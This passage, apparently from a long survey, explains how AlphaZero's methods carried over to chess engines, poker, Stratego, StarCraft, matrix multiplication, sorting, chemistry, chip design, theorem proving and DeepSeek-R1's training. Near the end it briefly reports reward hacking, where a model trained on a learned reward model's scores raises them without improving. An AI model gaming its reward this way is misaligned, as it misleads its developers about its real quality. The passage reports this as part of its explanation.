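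An NNUE is fast because it reuses most of its calculation from one position to the next. Its inputs are simple statements about the position, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Each statement has a list of, say, 256 numbers, and the first layer adds up the lists for all the statements that are true. With 30 pieces on the board, that takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. If the knight then moves to e5, the program subtracts the list for f3 and adds the one for e5, which takes only 512 steps. In many versions each statement also includes the position of a king, so the program has to redo the whole sum when that king moves. The later layers are small enough to calculate from scratch every time.

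Alpha-beta search steps through the tree one move at a time, so successive positions usually differ by only a piece or two, and an NNUE can update its previous calculation instead of starting over. An NNUE evaluates positions less accurately than AlphaZero's network, but the search can use it far more often. Trading accuracy for speed would probably work less well in Go, where a quick, crude evaluation is much less reliable.

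Chess players can compare the two designs directly because volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method for chess in a program called Leela Chess Zero. Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and again in early 2020. Stockfish has won all twelve seasons since then, with Leela the runner-up in ten of them. In the latest final, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newer program, Reckless, by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. A PlentyChess release note in *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026) mentions that Reckless also uses an NNUE.

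The size of the gap is less certain. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites one standard rating list from April 2026, with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. The same testers also keep a list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the ratings on that list as 4101 for Reckless, 4093 for Stockfish and 4080 for Leela, with a margin of error of 21 points for Leela. Unlike the other two, Leela needs a graphics card, so its rating depends a good deal on which card the testers use.

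The winning engine still relies partly on AlphaZero-style self-play, however. The Stockfish team trained the network in version 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. The best chess program now learns much of how to evaluate positions from a descendant of AlphaZero, but it still uses classical search to look ahead.

### Chess without search

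Networks can now also play good chess without looking ahead. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion examples and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on one machine. They then trained a transformer to predict these estimates. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

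The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people often resign lost positions where a program would play on.

They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search.

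| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 visits of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The transformer scored 2299 in this tournament, about the same as Leela's policy network. Even a modest search added at least 440 points to either program. ("Value network alone" means the program evaluates the position after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest evaluation.)

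The transformer's games show some of what a program loses without search. It receives only the current position, so it can't anticipate a draw by repetition. It also has trouble finishing games, because Ruoss and colleagues divided the chance of winning into 128 steps, and every clearly won position falls into the top one. A move that forces checkmate in three then looks no better than one that forces it in five, and the program can switch between winning plans without completing any. When the top five moves all looked completely winning, they let Stockfish choose the move, so the program did have some help from search in those positions.

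Leela's developers have since made their networks much stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that found the only drawing move in a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can't win but can stop the other side from winning. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level using only its policy, without search, though the best engines in 2026 all use search.

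### Playing without the rules

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a substitute for the exact rules that AlphaZero's search relies on. It has three learned functions:

1. The representation function turns what the program has observed, such as the last few screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
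3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

Suppose MuZero is playing a shooting game and its search evaluates moving left and then firing. It computes the hidden state from the screen once. The dynamics function predicts a reward of 0 for moving left and then 10 for firing, and the prediction function gives the resulting hidden state a value of 50. MuZero multiplies rewards and values by 0.997 for each step of delay, so it estimates the sequence at 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50, or about 59.7. Monte Carlo tree search passes that number back up the tree as usual, without running the real game.

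MuZero trains on stretches of recorded play, applying the dynamics function to five recorded actions in a row. Training adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards move closer to the real ones, the predicted values closer to the later results, and the action probabilities closer to how often the search visited each action. The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the screen, so it can leave out scenery that has no effect on the score.

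Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, and also learned a set of Atari video games. The Go result is more informative here because the only change was that the search used predictions from a learned model instead of an exact simulator. The search therefore did not need an exact simulator. MuZero still needed the real game for training, though, and the game software restricted it to legal moves on the actual board and determined the winner.

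MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor from Tsinghua University, exceeded the average score of human testers across 26 games after two hours of play per game. One of its main changes was an extra training signal that pushed the hidden state predicted by the dynamics function to match the one the representation function computes from the real next screen. In 2023, BBF did about as well with the same two hours and no tree search. Atari scores are therefore poor evidence that planning is necessary, which fits the finding of Hamrick and colleagues that search during play mattered far more in Go than in most of their tasks.

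### Hidden cards and pieces

In Go, a position has one correct value, however the players reached it. A very small poker game shows why this isn't true when players have hidden information. The pot holds one chip. Player A has either a winning card or a losing one, with equal probability, and player B can't see which. A may bet one chip. B can then fold and give up the pot, or call by adding one chip.

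A always bets with the winning card. B's expected payoff from calling depends on how often A bluffs by betting with the losing card.

| How often A bluffs with the losing card | B's average profit from calling |
|---|---|
| never | −1 |
| half the time | 0 |
| always | +0.5 |

B sees the same one-chip bet in every row. The value of calling depends on what A would have done with a card that A may not hold. There is also no single best move for a search to find. If A always bluffs, B should always call, and then A should stop bluffing. The players are in balance only when A bluffs with half the losing cards and B calls half the time.

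The poker programs DeepStack and Libratus, both from 2017, dealt with this by searching over a different kind of position, which combined the public information with a probability for every hand each player might hold. DeepStack's value network therefore gave one value per hand. Both programs chose how often to make each move using counterfactual regret minimisation, which adds up how much more each alternative would have won and shifts probability towards those with the largest totals. In a two-player game, the average of the resulting strategies approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

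Libratus beat four poker professionals over 120,000 hands without using a neural network. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus often made very large "overbets", which were not part of top-level play at the time. Programs have been better than the best human players at two-player poker ever since.

DeepMind's Student of Games (2023) combined this kind of search with AlphaZero's self-play. Like MCTS, it grows its search tree selectively, but it uses regret minimisation instead of averaging. Its network estimates a value for every hand or other secret a player could have. The same algorithm learned Go, chess, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game about a hidden fugitive. It was more general than AlphaZero but weaker at Go and chess.

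A Texas hold'em player can have only 1,326 possible hands, so a program can feasibly search over all of them. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so DeepMind's program DeepNash did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash as the first program to reach expert level in a complex board game without using search in its learning method.

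Ordinary self-play tends to cycle between strategies in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock too often trains its copy to play paper, which then leads the program to favour scissors, and the cycle continues. DeepNash reduced this cycling by penalising the network for moving away from a reference strategy. Once training settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference and the process repeated. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash ranked third among players on Gravon, an online Stratego site. The best human players were still stronger.

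They no longer are. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, whereas they put the computing costs of the earlier industrial efforts in the millions. Ataraxos also brought search back, in a form that doesn't need to list every arrangement:

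1. A separate network, trained on self-play games, generates likely guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each guess, the program plays out its candidate moves a little way and evaluates the resulting positions.
3. It treats these values as if they came from training, and makes one more small adjustment to its strategy, for the current decision only.
4. It picks its move from the adjusted strategy, which can still be a random mixture.

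The match was a fairly demanding test. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and received an extra $100 for every win. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. Still, a person looking for weaknesses is a milder test than the trained adversaries that beat KataGo. The same techniques also worked outside Stratego, in Hanabi, where all the players cooperate, and in the Chinese card game dou dizhu, where two players team up against a third.

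### Many choices in real time

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and command armies, lacks nearly all the features that made Go convenient for computers. Players act at the same time, see only the parts of the map near their own units, and each have around 10²⁶ possible actions at any moment. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program, used no tree search.

AlphaStar began by learning from about 970,000 human games of StarCraft II, as the original AlphaGo had begun with human moves. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Human games mattered more in StarCraft II than in Go because an untrained program playing at random will almost never build a working army, so it has no useful wins to learn from.

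AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of programs. The main players trained against the whole league, including old versions, so that they could still beat earlier strategies. Other programs, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main players, much as the adversaries did with KataGo. DeepMind made these attacks part of the training from the start. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked players, but this did not show that it was better than the top professionals.

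A recent result suggests that neither imitation nor a league is always necessary. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer to play Generals.io, a real-time online strategy game with a hidden map. They used plain self-play for seven days on four GPUs, with winning or losing as the only reward. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and topped the public rankings in all ten weeks it competed. Training only on the most informative examples halved the computation per training step. Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft, so we can't conclude that AlphaStar's league was unnecessary.

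### What survived each change

| Program | What the game lacks compared with Go | How the program learned | Look-ahead during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess and shogi | symmetry and purely local rules | self-play | MCTS |
| Stockfish, chess | the same | positions scored by Leela | alpha-beta |
| MuZero, Atari | rules given in advance | its own play | MCTS on a learned model |
| Libratus, poker | open information | self-play, no network | search over possible hands |
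| DeepNash, Stratego | open information | self-play with a reference strategy | none |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | open information | self-play with changing penalties | search over sampled guesses |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | open information, turns, few choices | imitation, then a league | none |
| Straka's program, Generals.io | open information, turns | self-play | none |

Learning from the program's own games, or from a network that had learned that way, carried over to every game in the table. Monte Carlo tree search did not carry over to all of them. It works very well in chess, but an older search method with a faster evaluation function beats it even there. Some form of lookahead was still useful in chess, poker and Stratego, but the programmers had to adapt it to each game.

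A computer can score each of these games automatically and run it millions of times. Sokota and colleagues say their method can be applied to another problem only if someone can first build a fast and accurate simulator of it.

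## Case reports from science and engineering

Most problems in science and engineering have no opponent. To use AlphaZero's methods on them, researchers recast each problem as a one-player game, like solitaire. They have to specify the state (what the player sees), the legal moves, when the game ends, and the score. If they choose these well, a high-scoring game is a solution to the original problem.

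| Problem | State | Move | The game ends when | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply matrices in few steps | the part of the answer still missing | one multiplication | nothing is missing | −1 per move |
| Sort short lists quickly | the program so far and its effect on test lists | add one processor instruction | the program reaches a length limit | correctness and speed |
| Plan how to make a molecule | the molecules still to make | undo one chemical reaction | every molecule is available to buy | success or failure |
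| Compress a video | the frames encoded so far | choose a setting for the next frame | the video is complete | better or worse than earlier attempts |
| Prove a theorem | the statements still to prove | one proof step | nothing is left to prove | −1 per step |

The networks and the tree search then work much as they do in Go. But self-play no longer provides an opponent of the right strength, so several teams had to find another source of suitably difficult training problems.

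### Matrix multiplication as a seven-move game

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up much of the computing time in neural networks and scientific software. For two 2 by 2 matrices with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, numbered along the rows, the four entries of the product are:

```
c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃     c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃     c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄
```

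Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices the standard way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. The entries can themselves be blocks of a much larger matrix, and multiplying two blocks takes far longer than adding them. When a program applies Strassen's method to smaller and smaller blocks, the work for n by n matrices grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n^3.

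Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such shortcuts into a game and trained AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero, to play it. The starting position is a tensor, here a 4 by 4 by 4 block of 64 numbers. Eight of them are 1, one for each product in the formulas above, and the rest are 0. The tensor can be written as a flat table in which each cell stands for one product and names the entries of the result that need it.

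| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | c₁ | c₂ | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | c₁ | c₂ |
| a₃ | c₃ | c₄ | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0 | 0 | c₃ | c₄ |

In one move, the player multiplies a combination of the a's by a combination of the b's and adds the product to, or subtracts it from, some of the c's. Three lists of numbers, u, v and w, describe these choices. The game then subtracts from the tensor a block whose entry in position (i, j, k) is uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ, called a rank-one tensor. The player wins when every entry of the tensor is 0, and the number of moves equals the number of multiplications.

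The ordinary method clears one entry per move and wins in eight. Strassen's method can begin with the product (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), which is added to both c₁ and c₄, so u, v and w are all (1, 0, 0, 1). The product expands to a₁b₁ + a₁b₄ + a₄b₁ + a₄b₄, and all four terms go into both c₁ and c₄. Of these eight contributions, only a₁b₁ in c₁ and a₄b₄ in c₄ are correct. The other six appear with a minus sign in the new position, and later moves have to cancel them.

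| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −c₄ | c₂ | 0 | −c₁ − c₄ |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | c₁ | c₂ |
| a₃ | c₃ | c₄ | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | −c₁ − c₄ | 0 | c₃ | −c₁ |

The tensor now has 12 nonzero entries instead of 8. Here is the whole game.

| Move | Product | Goes into | Nonzero entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | +c₁, +c₄ | 12 |
| 2 | (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | +c₃, −c₄ | 12 |
| 3 | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | +c₂, +c₄ | 12 |
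| 4 | a₄(b₃ − b₁) | +c₁, +c₃ | 10 |
| 5 | (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | −c₁, +c₂ | 8 |
| 6 | (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | +c₄ | 4 |
| 7 | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | +c₁ | 0 |

After five moves, Strassen's method leaves as many nonzero entries as there were at the start, while the ordinary method leaves only three. A program that scored positions by counting these entries would rate the ordinary method higher until the last move, even though it is slower. Counting captured stones misleads a Go program in a similar way.

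For most larger matrices, the player has more than 10¹² possible moves each turn, so AlphaTensor searches only a sample generated by its network. Breaking a tensor into rank-one pieces is hard, but Fawzi and colleagues could easily make positions with known solutions by adding up random pieces, a shortcut that Go lacks. Training on 5 million of these positions together with AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone.

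AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and improved on some records. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, it multiplied 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. In ordinary arithmetic, it multiplied a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80. Anyone can check these results by multiplying out the formulas, so they are much more certain than a match score.

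Other methods have since beaten several of AlphaTensor's results. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer in Linz rearranged its 96-multiplication solution for 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 to use 95. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's best solution for 5 by 5 matrices used 98 multiplications. By 2025, random walks from one solution to another, with no neural network, had reduced this to 93. In the same year DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite programs, found a method with 48 multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers. AlphaTensor had got below 49 only modulo 2. AlphaTensor's results show that AlphaZero's method can lead to new discoveries in mathematics, but they don't show that the problem needed such an elaborate method.

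### Sorting with one instruction fewer

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaDev, which builds programs one processor instruction at a time. Its best-known results are routines for sorting three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly. AlphaDev's routines had 17, 28 and 42 instructions, compared with 18, 28 and 46 for the best existing ones.

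AlphaDev saved one instruction in sorting three numbers by removing a copy. The standard routine for numbers A, B and C puts B and C in order, then A and C, then the two smaller numbers. According to justine's web page (2023), a programmer's site, each step takes four instructions, one of which copies a number so that it isn't overwritten. After the first step, B is no larger than C, so the smallest of the three must be the smaller of A and B. The program can therefore find it without the result of comparing A and C, which makes one of the copies unnecessary.

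The new routines are now part of a standard library for C++. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the routines made sorting up to 70% faster for five numbers and about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000. Most of the 70% can't have come from the instructions that AlphaDev saved, since the library's version for five numbers has 43 instructions, only three fewer than the best earlier routine. Mankowitz and colleagues also credit the switch to code without branches. The library's old code had branches, though the earlier routines did not.

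Simpler methods can find the same shortcuts. Mankowitz and colleagues tested a random search that makes small changes to a program and usually keeps the ones that help. It matched AlphaDev on all three of these tasks with less computation when it started from a good existing routine, but it failed when it started from nothing. Soon after the paper appeared, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos showed that the language model GPT-4 could also find the unnecessary instruction when he gave it the existing code.

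A shorter sorting routine is not always faster. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presents a plain C++ routine for sorting three numbers that compiles to 18 instructions. AlphaDev's routine has 17, but in single test runs it took about 6% longer with one compiler and 24% longer with another.

The case for AlphaDev is stronger for routines that accept lists of varying length. These routines contain branches, so the number of instructions doesn't predict speed well, and timing every candidate would have made random search impractically slow. AlphaDev learned to predict running time, so it had to measure less than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Its routines were about 4% to 6% faster than the human-written ones, and also faster than the best ones random search found when it started from a good program.

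### Planning chemical syntheses

Chemists plan how to make a molecule by working backwards. They find a reaction that would produce it, then reactions that would produce the ingredients, and continue until they can buy all the remaining ingredients. Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017), in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, treated this as a game and used AlphaGo's search, including its rule for choosing which move to explore. They titled an earlier paper *Towards "AlphaChem"* (2017).

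"Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI" (2018) plans routes to a target molecule using 301,671 rules extracted from 12.4 million published reactions. About 46,000 of the rules apply to an average molecule, compared with about 250 legal moves in a typical Go position, but a route rarely has more than 15 to 20 steps. A policy network picks at most 50 rules to consider for each molecule. Leaving out so many moves in a two-player game could mean missing the opponent's best reply, but in synthesis planning, missing a good reaction does little harm as long as another route works.

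Self-play was impossible because the program had no way to check its moves. Testing a reaction requires a laboratory experiment or a calculation that usually takes even longer. Segler and colleagues trained a second network to filter out reactions that would probably fail. They kept playouts instead of training a value network because how easily a chemist can make a molecule depends on which ingredients are for sale.

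The test set contained 497 molecules first published after the period covered by the training data. With a minute for each molecule, the program, which used MCTS, found routes for 92%. An older search method found routes for 71% when the same policy network guided it, and for 4% with a hand-written rule. With up to 15 minutes for each molecule, MCTS found routes for 95% and the older search with the network found them for 84%. The network therefore mattered more than the choice of search, though MCTS helped too.

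A route that looks plausible on paper may fail in the lab. As a partial check, 45 chemists compared routes for nine molecules without knowing which came from the program and which from the literature. They chose the program's routes 57% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. They chose the program's routes 68% of the time over those from the older search with the hand-written rule. Both tests measured how plausible the routes looked to chemists, and nobody made the molecules to check them.

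### Video compression and computer memory

DeepMind applied MuZero, which learns its own model of how a game works, to two industrial problems. The reported gain was about 4% on each, but the two figures mean quite different things.

A video encoder has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame while keeping the whole file under a target size. Saving data on a quiet scene leaves more for a busy one later, so looking ahead helps. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, had MuZero choose a setting from 0 to 255 for every frame. Compression has no opponent, so they counted an attempt as a win if it beat the running average of the program's earlier attempts at the same video and target size.

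DeepMind researchers compared MuZero with the standard controller in libvpx, a widely used open-source encoder, on 3,062 five-second clips. At equal quality, MuZero's files were 6.28% smaller on average when quality was measured by pixel errors, but only 1.88% smaller with VMAF, a measure meant to match what viewers perceive. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that the 4% saving comes from use on part of YouTube's live traffic, but does not say which quality measure was used. MuZero searched 200 steps per frame in training but did not search at all when encoding the test clips, because encoders have to be fast.

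The other problem is managing memory on chips that run neural networks. These chips have a small fast memory and a large slow one, and the compiler (the software that prepares a program for the chip) has to decide whether and when to put each piece of data in the fast memory. In *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023) reduced about 10¹² possible decisions at each step to three: copy the data into fast memory, keep it there if it is already there, or leave it in slow memory. They trained MuZero from scratch on each of 60 programs, for up to a day each.

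MuZero improved on Google's compiler for 33 of the 60 programs. The largest speedup was 87%, but in the worst case a program ran at less than half its previous speed. The average gain was 0.59%. The 4.05% in the paper's summary comes from running both methods on each program and keeping the better result. Suppose one program becomes 10% faster and another 10% slower. The average gain is zero, but keeping the old version of the second program raises it to 5%. This is a sensible way to use the system, though most of the 4.05% comes from discarding the cases where MuZero did worse.

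The failures occurred because MuZero's score was only an estimate of the time saved. Measuring a program's actual speed meant compiling it, which could take tens of minutes. Higher scores went with faster programs in the three best cases, but score and speed were poorly related in the three worst, so learning to raise the score didn't reliably make those programs faster. Go programs don't have this problem because they train on the actual result of the game.

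### The dispute over AlphaChip

The most disputed case is the chip-design system that Google later named AlphaChip. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it could arrange a chip's large components in under six hours, with layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on power use, speed and area. The system places one component at a time on a grid and receives a single score at the end, based on estimates of wire length and crowding. Like AlphaGo, it uses reinforcement learning with policy and value networks, but it does not use tree search.

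Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's AlphaChip method and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, usually gave better chip layouts. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, argued that the *Nature* paper left out data and comparisons needed to support its claims. Goldie and Mirhoseini replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training on other chips, used much less computing power and stopped training too early. They also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip for several generations of its own TPUs.

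Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it helpful, but not that it beats a well-tuned older method given the same computing time, which is what the critics dispute. Outsiders can't test this on the original designs because Google has not published them.

Percentages in case reports can't be compared across fields because the baselines differ. Mandhane and colleagues compared MuZero with a default setting, while AlphaTensor had to beat records that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Unpublished failures also make the number of successes hard to interpret. Segler and colleagues had the same problem because chemistry journals seldom report failed reactions. They had to generate 100 million artificial failures to train their filter, but nobody can fill in the missing reports about AlphaZero that way.

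### AlphaProof

In mathematics, unlike in chemistry and chip design, a computer can check every move quickly and reliably. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A user states a theorem and applies tactics, short commands that each carry out a step of reasoning. After every tactic, Lean shows what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, a small, trusted part of the software checks the whole proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems by treating this process as a game.

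AlphaProof's network takes what remains to be proved as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A tactic can be almost any line of text, so the search tries a sample of suggestions instead of a fixed list of legal moves. Some tactics split the task. For example, to prove "P and Q", one has to prove P and Q separately. If P needs 3 more steps and Q needs 8, AlphaProof values the position at −8, the value of the harder part. The search therefore looks for the best tactic but judges a split by its hardest part, much as minimax judges a move by the opponent's strongest reply.

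Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof learned from human work before it taught itself. Its network trained first on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. The self-taught stage needed a supply of problems, because mathematics has no single starting position that leads to all the others, as a game of Go has. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing about 80 million versions in total. Mistranslated problems were still usable, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The self-taught stage took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for 20 days.

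For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn after it receives the problem. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases or more general statements, and AlphaProof trains on them with the same method as before. The table shows how much of two test sets it solved. The olympiad set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | Past olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
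|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long gained about 11 percentage points on each set. Training on variants gained more, but it used at least 100 times as much computation as the longer search, so the table doesn't show which method would gain more from the same amount of computation.

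At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems, and AlphaProof was generally weak in that field. With the most computation, it solved 20% of past combinatorics problems, compared with 76% of past number theory problems.

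AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the contestants. Each of its solutions took two to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Lean verified the proofs, so these differences don't cast doubt on them. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question, so people still had to get the translation right.

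### Which systems descend from AlphaGo

Many DeepMind systems have names beginning with "Alpha", but people disagree about how many owe their methods to AlphaGo. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof its most direct descendant. He also says that DeepMind applied AlphaGo's approach in AlphaEvolve, in the Deep Think mode of its language model Gemini, and in an "AI co-scientist" that has programs debate hypotheses. Dean also counts AlphaProof as a descendant, along with AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaChip and the industrial uses of MuZero. But she tentatively thinks that AlphaFold, AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve do not inherit AlphaGo's ideas. She gives no reasons, so her view should be checked against how each of the three works.

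AlphaGo's success encouraged the work on AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, but AlphaFold's method came from elsewhere. AlphaFold 2, the version that made its name, learned mainly from structures that scientists had already determined by experiment. It has no moves, search tree or reward. Fortune (2020) reported that the work had not relied on DeepMind's game-playing techniques. Hassabis writes that AlphaGo's victory in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for scientific problems, but he doesn't quite claim that AlphaFold used those techniques.

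AlphaCode (2022) wrote programs for coding competitions. A language model generated up to a million programs for each problem, and the system discarded those that failed the example tests, grouped similar ones together and submitted at most ten. It used neither tree search nor self-play, and Hassabis does not include it on his list.

AlphaEvolve is the only case where there is a real disagreement. It keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to modify the better ones, tests the results and repeats. Hassabis compares this exploration of possible programs to AlphaGo's search for the best move, and both systems do score results automatically. But AlphaEvolve has no tree of moves and does not train a policy or value network on what it finds. It is closer to the random search that Mankowitz and colleagues compared with AlphaDev, except that a language model proposes the changes.

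## Language models: what was taken over from Go and what was not

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text, so it is in effect a policy network for text. In its first training stage, it learns to predict what people wrote next, much as AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs. Since about 2024, developers have added a second stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

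### The two training loops

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this second stage in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on problems in mathematics, programming and logic by repeating four steps:

1. The model writes 16 separate answers to a problem, each with its reasoning first and the final answer last.
2. A program scores them. It compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases. Answers also earn a reward for following the required format.
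3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive result more likely, and those in answers with a negative result less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward, leaving out the reward for format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

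The group's average estimates how well the model is likely to do on this problem, which is part of what a value network does. DeepSeek also penalised the model for moving too far from a reference version, and replaced that version every 400 steps. DeepNash used much the same method in Stratego.

Despite the "Zero" in its name, the model learned more like the original AlphaGo than like AlphaGo Zero.

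| | AlphaGo, 2015–16 | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | human games | random play | human text |
| Practises by | self-play without search | self-play with search | repeated attempts without search |
| The policy learns from | the result | the search's visits | the result |
| Source of the score | rules of Go | rules of Go | known answers and test cases |
| Look-ahead in use | MCTS | MCTS | written reasoning |

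Learning from the result alone has the same weakness here as in AlphaGo, because training reinforces any mistakes in an answer that happens to end correctly. DeepSeek made up for this by having its model write about 5.3 million answers in training, close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. The company had not given it worked examples of the reasoning it was supposed to produce. But its earlier training had included a great deal of mathematics written by people, so its result is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero's that a program can learn without humans. The model's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore went back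 to training by imitation, starting with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

### No natural end, and often no score

A Go game ends when both players pass, but a text can go on indefinitely. DeepSeek initially limited answers to 32,768 tokens. When it doubled the limit late in training, their length and accuracy both jumped.

The lack of a reliable score is a more serious problem. No program can check whether an essay is good or a piece of advice is helpful. For such tasks, DeepSeek trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to score answers, using 66,000 pairs of answers that one of its older language models had compared. A language model trained on such scores can learn to produce answers that score well without being better, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen when it trained on the scores for too long. It used them only in the last 400 of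 the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, and it did not use a reward model for reasoning problems.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

Early in R1's development, DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo Zero's use of search, which R1's final method leaves out. It had the model search for answers with MCTS and tried to train on what the search found. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, gives two reasons why DeepSeek abandoned this.

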